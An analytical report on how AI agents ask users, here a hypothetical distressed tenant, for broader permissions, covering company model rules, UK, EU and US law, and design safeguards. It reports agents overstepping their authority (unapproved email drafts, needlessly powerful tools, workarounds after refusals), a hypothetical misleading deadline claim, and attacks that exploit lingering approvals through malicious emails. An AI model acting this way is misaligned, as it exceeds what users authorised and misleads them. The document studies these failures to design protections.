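Xu and colleagues' rule for autonomy situations is to "never treat agreement as authorization". Taken literally, it would stop a frightened user from authorising anything, including the letter that might save her home. Their reasons support a weaker and more sensible rule, that in these situations an agent needs more than the user's agreement. People under pressure may state a decision firmly, and people who have gradually handed their judgement to a system may be quite happy about it, so agreement is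 poor evidence that the decision is their own. Xu and colleagues want attention paid to how the person decided, including whether they had real alternatives and were free to disagree.

### The privacy cost of guessing

When an assistant infers that Dana is panicking, it creates new personal information about her. She gave it access to her email so that it could draft replies, and she may never have told anyone how she was coping. The company now holds an intimate claim about her, which may be false, as most flags in the example were.

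The same inference could also harm Dana, because a company could time its next request using a detector built to protect her. And if she learned that mentioning her fear led to restrictions, she might stop mentioning it. Xu and colleagues note that users learn which disclosures trigger group rules, but the same could happen in a situation-based system.

They propose four safeguards:

- The system should infer only what the response requires.
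- Its assessment should expire with the situation and leave no lasting label on the user.
- Users should be able to dispute the assessment and have that make a difference.
- Intrusive responses should match the severity of the situation, and reversible ones are preferable.

The first safeguard helps a great deal in Dana's case. The assistant needs to notice only that the request is large and open-ended and that she has just received an eviction notice, and it already has both facts. It can then offer her a smaller permission without deciding whether she is anxious or depressed.

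The second is harder to keep, because Xu and colleagues also want systems to detect when a user is becoming attached, and they acknowledge that the pattern shows only across many conversations. A system that deletes its assessment every night can't detect eight months of growing dependence. It could keep the conversations and reassess them each time, but that still means storing eight months of Dana's private life to protect her. For dependence at least, protecting users means giving up some of their privacy, and the proposal doesn't say how to weigh the two.

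OpenAI's current rules create a similar problem for the third safeguard. The company revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*), adding a part on how models should use memories and earlier conversations. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), summarises the guidance: a model should adapt to what it knows of the user without generalising too far or revealing private information, and where possible should work the information in silently or naturally. This works well when the model remembers that someone is vegetarian. But if an assistant silently offered Dana less because it thought she was distressed, she would have no chance to correct it.

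### What OpenAI tells its models

The revised Spec groups OpenAI's guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which for Dana would include the eviction notice and the hour.

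In the 2025 edition, OpenAI promised not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". This was one of its red lines, the principles it applies wherever its models run. According to Mowshowitz, the red lines did not change in October 2026.

In the passage most relevant to doubtful consent, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI discusses what users would want if they thought again. It gives the example of someone who might later regret sending an angry email. Its model, GPT, can point this out and help the user reflect, but its guess about what the user would then decide does not count as the user's decision. OpenAI worries that a model which privately works out what somebody "really" wants will replace the person's judgement with its own.

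This rule gives fairly clear guidance about Dana's letter. If she writes something furious to her landlord at 1 a.m., GPT can suggest waiting until morning, but the decision to send it is hers. The same rule forbids GPT to treat a prediction that she would agree to the payment authority as her actual consent.

The guidance is less clear about asking Dana for more authority. Mowshowitz reports that GPT should check with users when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection, and also when it finds a new opportunity they might want. The first instruction would have GPT check again before acting on Dana's yes, but the second could be why it asked her for payment authority.

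In October OpenAI also lowered the authority level of its principle that models should control and communicate *side effects*, the consequences of an agent's actions beyond what the user asked for. The principle had been at the root level, which nobody outside the company can override. OpenAI moved it to the user level, so a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, though it may change little in practice. A user in Dana's position could tell the agent to ignore side effects, and the agent would then have to judge whether she was in a fit state to give that instruction.

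In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI also ranks developers who build products on its models above the users of those products, and gives the developers broad latitude within its own limits. Mowshowitz finds this order basically unchanged. A company that built Dana's assistant on GPT could presumably instruct it to suggest wider permissions whenever they would be useful. OpenAI's limits would rule out manipulating her into accepting, but an accurate, polite request at a bad moment may not count as manipulation.

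OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also describes a commitment to optimise the model's responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that does the user no good. A model that pressed Dana for authority because the company would gain from it would break that commitment. But the commitment applies to the model's responses, so it doesn't cover an "Always allow" button that a designer put on every approval card.

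### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers much of the same ground as OpenAI's document, but Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's as principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as centred on character and virtue. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave.

In the January 2026 text, Anthropic asks Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. It wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to care about users' long-term wellbeing as well as what they want now. It accepts reliance on Claude if users would endorse it on reflection. It also compares Claude to a conscientious professional, who does only what they have been asked and authorised to do and handles any access they are given responsibly.

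Both companies would reject a false claim about the 9 a.m. deadline and leave the final decision about the letter to Dana. They differ more in what guides a model when its instructions don't cover a case. Outsiders can check rules more easily, for example by looking at whether GPT treated a prediction as a decision, but rules only help if someone has thought of the case. A model trained to act like a good professional might handle an unexpected case better, because a decent solicitor would not ask a client at 1 a.m. for open-ended control of her money. However, it is harder to say afterwards that such a model broke a particular instruction.

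These principles do not settle whether an agent should ask someone who is plainly distressed for more authority. Respect for Dana's autonomy is a reason to ask her and accept her answer, while concern for her wellbeing is a reason to wait. Helpfulness might also favour asking, since paying her arrears tonight could be what she needs. Each company tells its model to weigh such things, but the principles do not specify how much distress should make it wait, or for how large a permission. They also do not settle what the agent should do if Dana agrees, it suggests sleeping on it, and she repeats that she wants it now. If the agent accepts her second yes, its caution has added only an extra confirmation, but if it refuses, it replaces her judgement with its own, which OpenAI warns against.

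Worked examples could help, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

### Do models follow these rules?

OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) advises German businesses that they can find out how closely a model follows it only by using the model. Anthropic warns that Claude might not always live up to the constitution, and promises to report the gaps openly, for example in its models' system cards. Some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

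OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned early results on how well models followed the rules, but it dates from early 2025, and better models have long since replaced those. OpenAI's October 2025 study of sensitive conversations, which also produced its estimate of emotional attachment, has more relevant figures. An automated grader scored a new version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in which users showed signs of emotional reliance. It judged 97% of the replies to be what OpenAI wanted, up from 50% for the previous version. On difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the score rose from 77% to 91%.

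The large improvement suggests that developers can change this sort of behaviour quickly when they try. But OpenAI wrote the standard, built the grader and chose the conversations. Clinicians it asked to rate replies agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time, so a score of 97% shows agreement with OpenAI's standard more than with clinicians in general. The test was also about what ChatGPT said to people who were upset, and a model could speak kindly to Dana throughout while still asking her for £1,500 a month.

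The failures already seen in agents are closer to her case. Claude's unapproved email draft, and most of the misses Anthropic examined in its early automated check, came from a model reading more into the user's words than the user meant. Distressed people write loosely, so an agent that does this would take a message like "do whatever you have to" as broad permission.

A developer could test this directly and cheaply by writing pairs of conversations with the same task and available permissions, differing only in whether the user was calm or frightened. The developer could then count how often the agent asked for more than the task needed and how often it mentioned a smaller option, and record what it did when a frightened user said yes. That would cover versions (a) and (c) of Dana's case. Version (b) would take longer to test because dependence develops over months. Xu and colleagues argue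 that only tests that follow an interaction over time can detect harm of that kind.

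## What does the law require of such a request?

OpenAI and Anthropic can change the rules they wrote for their own models, but not the law. A company that breaks the law may be fined, lose the right to rely on a user's consent, or both. Several statutes cover parts of an agent's request for more authority, but no single statute covers all of it. A user's tap to approve the request can be valid consent under one statute and invalid under another.

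The answer also depends on where the user lives. Dana is in the UK, so UK consumer law and the UK's version of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, protect her. If a tenant in Dublin received the same request, the GDPR itself and the EU's AI Act would apply. For a tenant in Chicago, American consumer law would apply.

### One tap, three legal effects

If Dana taps "Allow", she may at the same time be consenting to the company's use of her personal data, agreeing to a contract or to new terms in an existing one, and switching on a technical authorisation that lets the agent send and pay.

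| | Data-protection consent | Contractual agreement | Technical authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | The company may use her data for a stated purpose | Both sides must keep to the terms | The agent's actions go through |
| Test | Was her agreement free, specific, informed and unambiguous? | Would a reasonable person take the tap as agreement? | Did the system receive a valid tap or login? |
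| How it ends | She withdraws it, at any time | Under its own terms, or because a court sets it aside | Someone changes the setting, or the access expires |

English contract law judges agreement mainly by people's words and conduct, so a frightened user who misread the terms has usually still agreed to them. Even someone who lacked mental capacity is bound unless the other party knew or should have known about the incapacity. It is unclear whether a company counts as knowing what its model has read, but a company whose assistant has seen an eviction notice and the words "I can't think" would struggle to claim it had no warning.

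Conversely, Dana might validly consent to the assistant reading her bank transactions even if a term making her pay for all its mistakes is unfair and therefore not binding on her under the Consumer Rights Act 2015.

Technical authorisation is the weakest evidence of consent. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the provider's record that someone used the card or app is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised it. A log entry showing that someone approved an agent's request at 1.04 a.m. is a similar kind of record.

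### Consent under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, a company that relies on a person's consent to use their data must be able to prove that the person gave it. Consent must be *informed*, so the person must at least know who will use the data and why. It must also be *specific* to particular purposes, with separate choices for unrelated ones. A single button covering Dana's mailbox, her bank account and whatever else the assistant might find useful would probably not be specific enough, even if she were calm when she pressed it.

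Consent is *freely given* only if the person can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. Anyone judging this must pay particular attention to whether the company made a service conditional on data the service didn't need. If an assistant refused to draft letters until its user linked a bank account, her consent would therefore be doubtful, and nobody would have to settle the philosophical question of whether the assistant had threatened her.

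The GDPR's preamble also says that consent is unlikely to be freely given where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides. Its main example is a public authority, but the EU's Court of Justice applied the idea to Meta in a 2023 case. The court held that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, though its dominance counts against the consent being valid. Users must be able to refuse data uses that the service doesn't need and still get an equivalent service, if necessary for a reasonable fee. UK courts may consider that ruling but need not follow it. The court was concerned with market power. Dana's eight months of reliance are more personal, but they make it similarly hard for her to refuse.

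The GDPR sets no test of an adult's capacity to consent and does not mention distress. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, comes closer to addressing these in its 2020 guidelines on consent. It says consent is invalid if pressure prevents a free choice. It also warns of "click fatigue" and makes companies responsible for dealing with it, so a company that shows users too many prompts can't simply blame them for not reading.

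The conditions for consent apply only when a company relies on consent, which is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. If Dana asks for a reply to her landlord, the company can read the landlord's email without meeting these conditions, because it needs to read it to perform its contract with her. The conditions matter most for data the task doesn't require, but they also matter for sensitive information, such as the news of her sister's illness, because a contract with Dana can't justify using it.

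If the company needed consent and didn't have it, its use of the data was unlawful. The regulator can fine it up to £17.5 million (€20 million in the EU) or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the user can claim compensation. She can also withdraw consent at any time, as easily as she gave it, but withdrawal does not make earlier lawful use unlawful.

### The AI Act's two bans

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, and two of the bans, which have applied since February 2025, could cover a permission request. The first protects everyone from AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The second forbids systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

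Under either ban, the authority must prove that the system materially distorted someone's behaviour, or was meant to, and that this caused or was reasonably likely to cause *significant* harm. Under the first, it must also prove that the technique appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision and led them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The company need not have intended any of this.

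Under the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans, a "social or economic situation" can be temporary, as with a spell of unemployment or over-indebtedness. But the guidelines exclude states such as loneliness, because anyone can experience them and they are not specific to a social or economic position. A Dublin tenant facing eviction over debts might therefore qualify, while her equally frightened neighbour, whose landlord wants to sell, might not. Someone who relies on an assistant because she has few friends would not qualify on that basis. The neighbour and the lonely user could still invoke the first ban, but that would require proof of manipulation. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which may interpret the phrase differently.

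The harm threshold narrows the bans further. Under the guidelines, financial and psychological harm can be significant, depending on its severity, duration and reversibility and on how vulnerable the person was. Losing the rent money and then the home would presumably count. But granting a permission does no immediate harm, and an agent allowed to spend £1,500 a month might spend it well. An authority would have to show that giving this permission to this agent was likely to lead to significant harm. That may be possible for a system built to drain accounts, but it looks very difficult for an ordinary assistant that made a badly timed request.

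A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not specify whether the user's agreement still binds her, so she would have to rely on contract or data protection law to get out of it.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would come much closer to addressing the problem. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on the proposal, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). If they agree on the law, it would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

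Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would forbid traders to run online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. An annex would list ten manipulative designs, known as dark patterns, that are always unfair, so a regulator would only have to prove that the company used one. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš), a Czech report, adds presenting refusal as the wrong choice and making the highlighted option look like the only one.

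An assistant that kept asking for payment authority every few days after the user refused would clearly be at legal risk. One that falsely claimed it needed full access to meet a deadline would make the highlighted option look like the only one. But a single, accurate request at 1 a.m. matches none of these descriptions. Anyone challenging it would have to rely on the general rules and on the user's vulnerability.

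Commentators disagree about how well the proposal deals with vulnerability. The current directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity. The new text would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome its recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, complains that being vulnerable is apparently "no longer enough".

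Both have a point, since the text covers more kinds of circumstance but requires them to be grave. An eviction notice should qualify. Exhaustion and loneliness, which Domínguez de Olazábal counts as situational vulnerability, might not, although a tired person can agree to give away as much as a frightened one. The wording is also close to a capacity test, because it concerns impaired judgement. It fits version (a) of Dana's case better than version (b), in which her judgement may be sound but she can't easily say no.

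To avoid turning protection into surveillance, the proposal's ban on harmful personalised pricing covers vulnerable consumers only where the trader knows of the vulnerability with reasonable certainty, and it does not oblige traders to process more data to find out. An assistant that had read a user's eviction notice would already know a good deal about that user's vulnerability.

Article 26 applies to companies that offer consumers software that can conclude contracts for them, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the Irish law firm William Fry. When a user first uses such an agent, she would have to choose expressly whether to confirm every contract, only some (for example, those above a price she sets) or none. She could change the setting at any time. Before she confirmed a contract, the agent would have to show her the key information,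 which Dolejš reports includes the price and the seller's identity. The company would also have to send her a lasting record of her choice.

This would improve on an "Always allow" button that appears mid-task, because the user would see the three options together. But full autonomy is one of them, and the Article, as Legal 500 describes it, gives no priority to the safer two. It also lets her switch to full autonomy at 1 a.m. A price limit may protect her less than she expects. If she asked to confirm only contracts above €50, the agent could make 30 purchases of €50 in a month and spend €1,500 without asking her, unless she had also set a total limit.

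Article 26 has other gaps in a case like Dana's. It concerns new contracts, so it would not obviously cover reading her mail, writing to her landlord or paying rent she already owed. It also does not cover financial services. A tenant desperate to clear her arrears might want her agent to find a loan, a purchase she would have particular reason to confirm. The EU's separate rules on consumer credit would still apply, but this law would not give her the right to choose how much autonomy her agent had.

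The strictest rule in the Article concerns conflicts of interest. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has any conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get the user's confirmation, whatever setting she chose. Legal 500 calls this a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". An agent funded by subscriptions could buy without asking, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time. But like the duty that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose, the rule does not cover the agent's request for broader authority.

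As Sibony and colleagues set out, Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new digital rules. Pestering a user until she gives up her choice to confirm every purchase could fall under this ban. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in the cross-border cases it handled itself.

### The company answers for its agent in the UK

In March 2026 the UK's competition authority, the CMA, told businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does, just as they are for what an employee does. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says this responsibility applies even when another firm designed or supplied the agent. A company that built Dana's assistant on another firm's model could not excuse a false 9 a.m. deadline by saying that the model generated it.

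Under the guidance, businesses should train agents not to mislead customers, whether by statement or omission, and to properly obtain any consent that consumer law requires. They should also test an agent before release, have people check its work, and act quickly when it goes wrong, especially if it deals with vulnerable customers. A firm that breaks the law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the people affected.

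The CMA wrote this guidance for firms whose agents deal with their customers, and its examples include refunds, marketing and queries. Dana's assistant also works for her, but when it asks her for £1,500 a month it is acting much like a salesperson, so the guidance fits that part of its work well.

The rules behind the guidance are mostly in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which bans misleading and aggressive practices. Some listed practices are always unfair. For others, the authority usually has to show that the practice was likely to change the average consumer's decision about a purchase, a payment or a contractual right. If the practice is aimed at a vulnerable group, or the company could have foreseen that it would affect that group in particular, the test is the effect on an average member of the group. Under the Act, people can be vulnerable because of their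 circumstances, without the gravity test in the EU's proposal. UK law may therefore already protect someone in Dana's position better than the proposed wording would.

It is less certain that every permission involves the kind of decision the law covers. Authority to spend money surely does, but free, read-only access to a mailbox is harder to fit in. Sibony and colleagues point out that the EU's proposal would count even the decision to keep using a service, which would make such access easier to include.

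### The American routes

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices. To prove deception, it must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that it mattered to their decision. If a company targets a particular group, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would have understood the message. Its 1983 policy statement gives the example of terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. The agency would likely apply the same test to a company that timed permission requests to reach users in a crisis.

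To prove unfairness, the agency must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that benefits elsewhere do not outweigh. A company's argument that the user could have avoided the injury by tapping "Decline" is weaker when the request left out what the permission would do. In 2016 a federal court held that Amazon had acted unfairly by billing parents for purchases their children made inside apps. Amazon's system accepted the children's taps as authorisation to charge the cards on file, but the parents who held the accounts had not given informed consent to the charges.

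Individuals cannot sue under the federal statute, though most states have similar laws that let them. They can also argue that a contract is *unconscionable*, which means that they had no real choice and that the terms unreasonably favoured the other side. In the classic case, from 1965, a store sold furniture to Ora Lee Williams on terms that let it take back everything she had bought over several years if she missed a payment on the latest item. The store knew she was supporting seven children on $218 a month. The appeals court held that judges could refuse to enforce such a contract and sent the case back for a decision on the facts.

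An assistant that has read its user's email may have as much information as that store did. But the user normally has to prove both halves of the argument, and the second, that the terms are one-sided, is hard to prove here. A permission that costs nothing to grant and that she can cancel at any time doesn't look one-sided on paper. She would have a stronger case against a term that made her pay for every mistake the agent made, and a court could strike out that term and leave the rest in place.

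States have also begun to regulate companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have procedures for users who express thoughts of suicide and, in certain circumstances, to tell people they are talking to a machine. New York's attorney general can seek penalties, and in California people harmed by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

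These laws protect some dependent users, but neither sets conditions for asking them for access to their money. They also may not apply to an assistant like Dana's. California's law covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs, with exceptions for bots used only for certain business and technical purposes, while New York's covers systems designed to simulate a continuing human relationship. Both laws probably exclude an assistant that only sorts the post, but they might cover one that remembers its user's worries and asks about them each morning. Its maker would then owe the user duties about suicide and disclosure.

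### Amazon against Perplexity

The most prominent court decision on agents' access came in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet assistant shops on Amazon for its users. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a trial court ordered Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on 4 August 2026. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

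The appeals court reasoned that the statute applies to a *person* who gains access to a computer. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's view that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On that reasoning, the user accessed Amazon's systems with the tool's help.

No user in that case claimed to have agreed under pressure, so the court had no reason to decide what makes a user's permission valid. It also said there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents, and limited its ruling to the meaning of access under the hacking laws. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) stresses that the court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including for torts (civil wrongs for which people can claim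 damages).

But if the agent's visit is legally the user's own, the user may also be responsible for it. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments in McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could bring claims against users. A tenant who let an agent into her accounts at 1 a.m. might have broken a contract with a website she never looked at, and she would have to explain why agreeing to the agent's request should not count against her.

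## How should a request for broader authority be designed?

Legal action usually comes after a request has caused harm. The company decides much earlier what its agent may ask for, in what words and how often, and those decisions cause most of the problems with the request to Dana. A better design would help her even if nobody knew how frightened she was.

### How products ask now

Michael and Roesner, who found Claude's unapproved email draft in their tests, also reviewed 21 proposals for letting users control an agent's permissions. Six of the proposals let users write rules in ordinary language. Others offer structured rules or a phone-style choice between "Always", "Once" and "Never". Five predict the right permissions from the context without asking the user.

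Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. Another two learn a rule from each answer and give users no way to reverse that rule. Nearly all the proposals guard against an agent that makes mistakes or obeys malicious text. Only one addresses the possibility that users may want protection from the company running the agent, which has its own interest in users saying yes.

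The five commercial agents did better on later changes, but users lacked control in other places. Claude's chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission, with no option to set an end date or a purpose. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions, and the agent opened Gmail freely. A new Claude Cowork session started without the old folder permissions, but reopening an old session restored them.

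Wang and colleagues found that permissions in working products tend to widen over time. Each "Always allow" click lets the agent do more, and its permissions stay that broad unless the user remembers to narrow them.

### Ask for the least that will do

Security engineers have long held that a program should have only the access its task requires, a principle they call least privilege. An agent that followed it would request the narrowest permission that finishes the job, or none if the job needs no new permission. People can understand a small permission more easily, and they don't have to work out for themselves that a smaller one was available, which many of the frightened patients failed to do.

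Models don't reliably choose the smaller option on their own. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models tasks with six tools each, three ordinary and three more powerful. Human reviewers removed any task that the ordinary tools couldn't complete, so the more powerful tools were never necessary, but models still picked them. *FORTIS* (2026) found the same tendency across model families in everyday conditions, without an attacker. When a tool lacked an optional feature, some models treated that as authorisation to use a more powerful tool that had it. An assistant might likewise ask for full control of Dana's outgoing mail because its drafting tool can't schedule a message.

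Labelling each tool with its level of privilege helps models avoid choosing tools more powerful than they need. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labels help more consistently when the model is also instructed to prefer the least powerful tool. These studies measured which tools models used, not what they asked users for, but a model that uses more powerful tools than it needs will probably also ask for more authority than it needs.

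So the product should not rely on the model to enforce the limit. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, point out that a budget written into an agent's instructions works only if the agent obeys it. They would have the booking service hold the card and enforce the spending limit. Dana's bank could likewise reject any payment above her limit, however the assistant interpreted her consent.

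The drawback is more requests, and people read the fiftieth less carefully than the first. An agent can reduce the number of requests by asking once per task and listing the steps, since users seem to judge plans better than single commands.

### Let permissions run out

A permission with no end date will outlast Dana's panic. Automatic expiry addresses this. The permission can end when the task is finished, on a fixed date, or at whichever comes first.

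*Lingering Authority* (2026) describes how this works for a coding agent. The agent starts with access to one part of a program, finds it needs a second file, and requests it. The agent can invoke an existing rule to get access but can't write a new one. The system grants the file under that rule and withdraws access when that part of the job is finished.

The best evidence that approvals should expire comes from attacks on agents whose approvals don't. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, studied eight coding agents and found that approvals often survived the task or session that justified them. They then let approvals that were legitimate when given build up in users' accounts through harmless work, and tried to exploit them later. In a simulation with 508 attacks, the leftover approvals raised the success rate by up to 35.1 percentage points, depending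 on the model. In 55 cases run on three real products, the average rise was 24.9 points.

Those cases involved programming tools and deliberate attacks, but an assistant that reads email is exposed in a similar way because anyone can email Dana. If she has approved payments in advance, the assistant could pay a convincing fake invoice next spring without checking with her.

Expiry also limits how much a mistaken approval can cost. If Dana's permission expired after three months, it would expose £4,500 instead of £18,000 in the first year. But someone with ten permissions that expire monthly would face 120 renewals a year, and would soon approve them without looking. Quarterly expiry would cut that to 40. Expiry can also do harm, for instance if the agent stops paying the electricity bill while its user is in hospital. The product should notify the user before a permission expires, and for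 essential bills it could let the user name someone else to receive the notice.

### Let the product describe the request

When a model writes its own request, it can include a calm-sounding reason for a dangerous action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) requires the program that carries out the model's actions to show its own warning before the agent's words, in a separate labelled row.

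For a permission request, that first row should be fixed text that the software fills in from the permission it is about to enforce, so the user sees the right figures even if the model has misunderstood the permission. The text would list the actions allowed, the limit, the end date, any smaller option and what the company gains. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners also care whether they can undo an action and work out afterwards what happened, so the text should cover those too. The model could add its reasons underneath, but should not be free to describe what happens if the user refuses. That rule would have prevented the false claim about Dana's 9 a.m. deadline.

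A fixed text addresses poor disclosure and some kinds of manipulation. Joshi checked that the warning comes first in one program, which Joshi also built, but did not test whether people then make better decisions. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which people approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gave them more of the relevant facts.

A standard text can still be slanted, because the company writes it. "Unlock full help" would be slanted even if it appeared in the same place every time. Companies could test the wording by showing it to people who have no stake in the answer and asking what they think they would lose by refusing. If many wrongly expect to lose the assistant, the wording needs changing.

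### Make refusing easy, and let it last

A fair request takes as many taps to refuse as to accept and gives both buttons the same prominence. Refusing it leaves the user with all the help they had before. These protections matter most to people who depend on the assistant, since they have the most to fear from refusing. The request should also state what happens if the user refuses. *Understanding Informed Consent* (2026), a study of patients in Romania, found that people commonly misunderstood the consequences of refusing a procedure, among other things.

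Refusing should arguably be slightly easier than accepting. Joshi suggests that a notification on a locked phone should let the user deny a request but not approve it. On a phone, "Always allow" should count as permission for one occasion, because the screen is too small to show what a standing permission covers. This would apply to Dana, who would be reading her request on a phone in bed.

The agent also needs a usable message when its request is refused. According to Joshi, a bare "denied" encourages a model to try again or look for a workaround. The message should identify who refused and make clear that the action did not happen. Joshi leaves open whether models then stop trying, so the software still has to block the action.

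A refusal gives a user little protection if the agent can ask again tomorrow, because a single yes grants standing authority. If a user has a 90% chance of refusing a request each time it is made, and each answer is independent, the chance that they refuse ten times in a row is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰). Real answers aren't independent, and some people become firmer with repetition, but asking again still gives the agent another chance at a yes.

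The product should therefore treat a refusal as settled for a long period, perhaps three months, unless the user raises the subject. A reworded request, or a broader one that includes the refused permission, should count as the same request. If the user doesn't answer a request card, the product should leave it unanswered. Joshi would allow one reminder but would never let the software answer for the user.

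Not asking again can disadvantage users whose needs change. Someone who refused calendar access in March may want it in April but not think to grant it. The product can list refused permissions in its settings, where the user can find them without the agent bringing them up. Companies will also get fewer agreements, since some users who would have given in on the fourth request will never agree, but that is hardly a reason to keep asking.

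### Ask the user to explain it back

Asking "Do you understand?" is a weak test of understanding. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirmed participants' understanding, mostly by asking whether participants had questions. But people who have missed the main point may not know what to ask. An earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent conversations found that staff had not confirmed understanding in nearly 83% of them.

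Clinicians have a better method called *teach-back*. As in Appelbaum's test of understanding, the patient repeats the explanation, but the clinician then corrects any mistakes and checks again. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) recommends opening with a line like "I want to make sure I explained correctly". This presents the check as a test of the explanation, so the patient has less reason to feel stupid.

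When the assistant asks Dana for payment authority, two questions would check most of what she needs to understand: "What could the assistant pay without asking you?" and "What happens if you say no?" The second also tests whether she thinks she has a choice. If she gets an answer wrong, the product should explain the permission more clearly. If she still can't say what it does, the product should offer a narrower one.

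Evidence from surgery suggests that teach-back helps a little. In a trial that Seely and colleagues describe, patients having one of four operations scored 71.4% on a comprehension test when the consent process included teach-back, against 68.2% without it. A gain of 3.2 points would not make up for a badly designed request. Results elsewhere in medicine are often better. In one emergency department study, patients retained more of their discharge instructions after teach-back, whatever their age or education. Those patients were probably more like Dana than people awaiting planned surgery are, but they were learning how to look after themselves rather than deciding whether to consent.

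Teach-back is also harder to do well in software. A clinician can hear hesitation and make allowances for a clumsy answer. A model might accept an answer it should have questioned, especially if its maker benefits when users agree, or reject a good answer from someone who writes poorly or in a second language. Users could also copy the explanation instead of putting it in their own words. Even a perfect answer doesn't show that the choice was free, because Dana could describe the permission accurately while her brother stood over her. Teach-back is worth the trouble for open-ended spending or control of an account, but asking for it before every calendar entry would soon lead users to copy their answers.

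### Make serious permissions wait

Under the Gambling Commission's *RTS 12 financial limits*, part of the UK rules for online gambling, customers who ask to raise a limit they set must wait at least 24 hours and then confirm that they still want the increase. Reductions take effect immediately. If the customer does nothing after asking for an increase, the lower limit stays in place, so someone who asked on impulse doesn't have to remember to cancel the request.

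Google has built something similar into Android. Its Android Developers Blog (2026) explains that scammers use threats of financial ruin, legal trouble or harm to a relative to rush people into installing malicious software. Android Developers' *Android developer verification balancing openness and choice with safety* lists the steps for installing apps from unverified developers. Users enable a mode in the phone's settings, confirm that nobody is coaching them, and restart the phone, which cuts off any caller or remote viewer. They then wait a day and confirm with a fingerprint, face or similar check. Google began rolling this out in August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Google Tightens Android Sideloading* (2026), so it is early to judge how many scams it has stopped.

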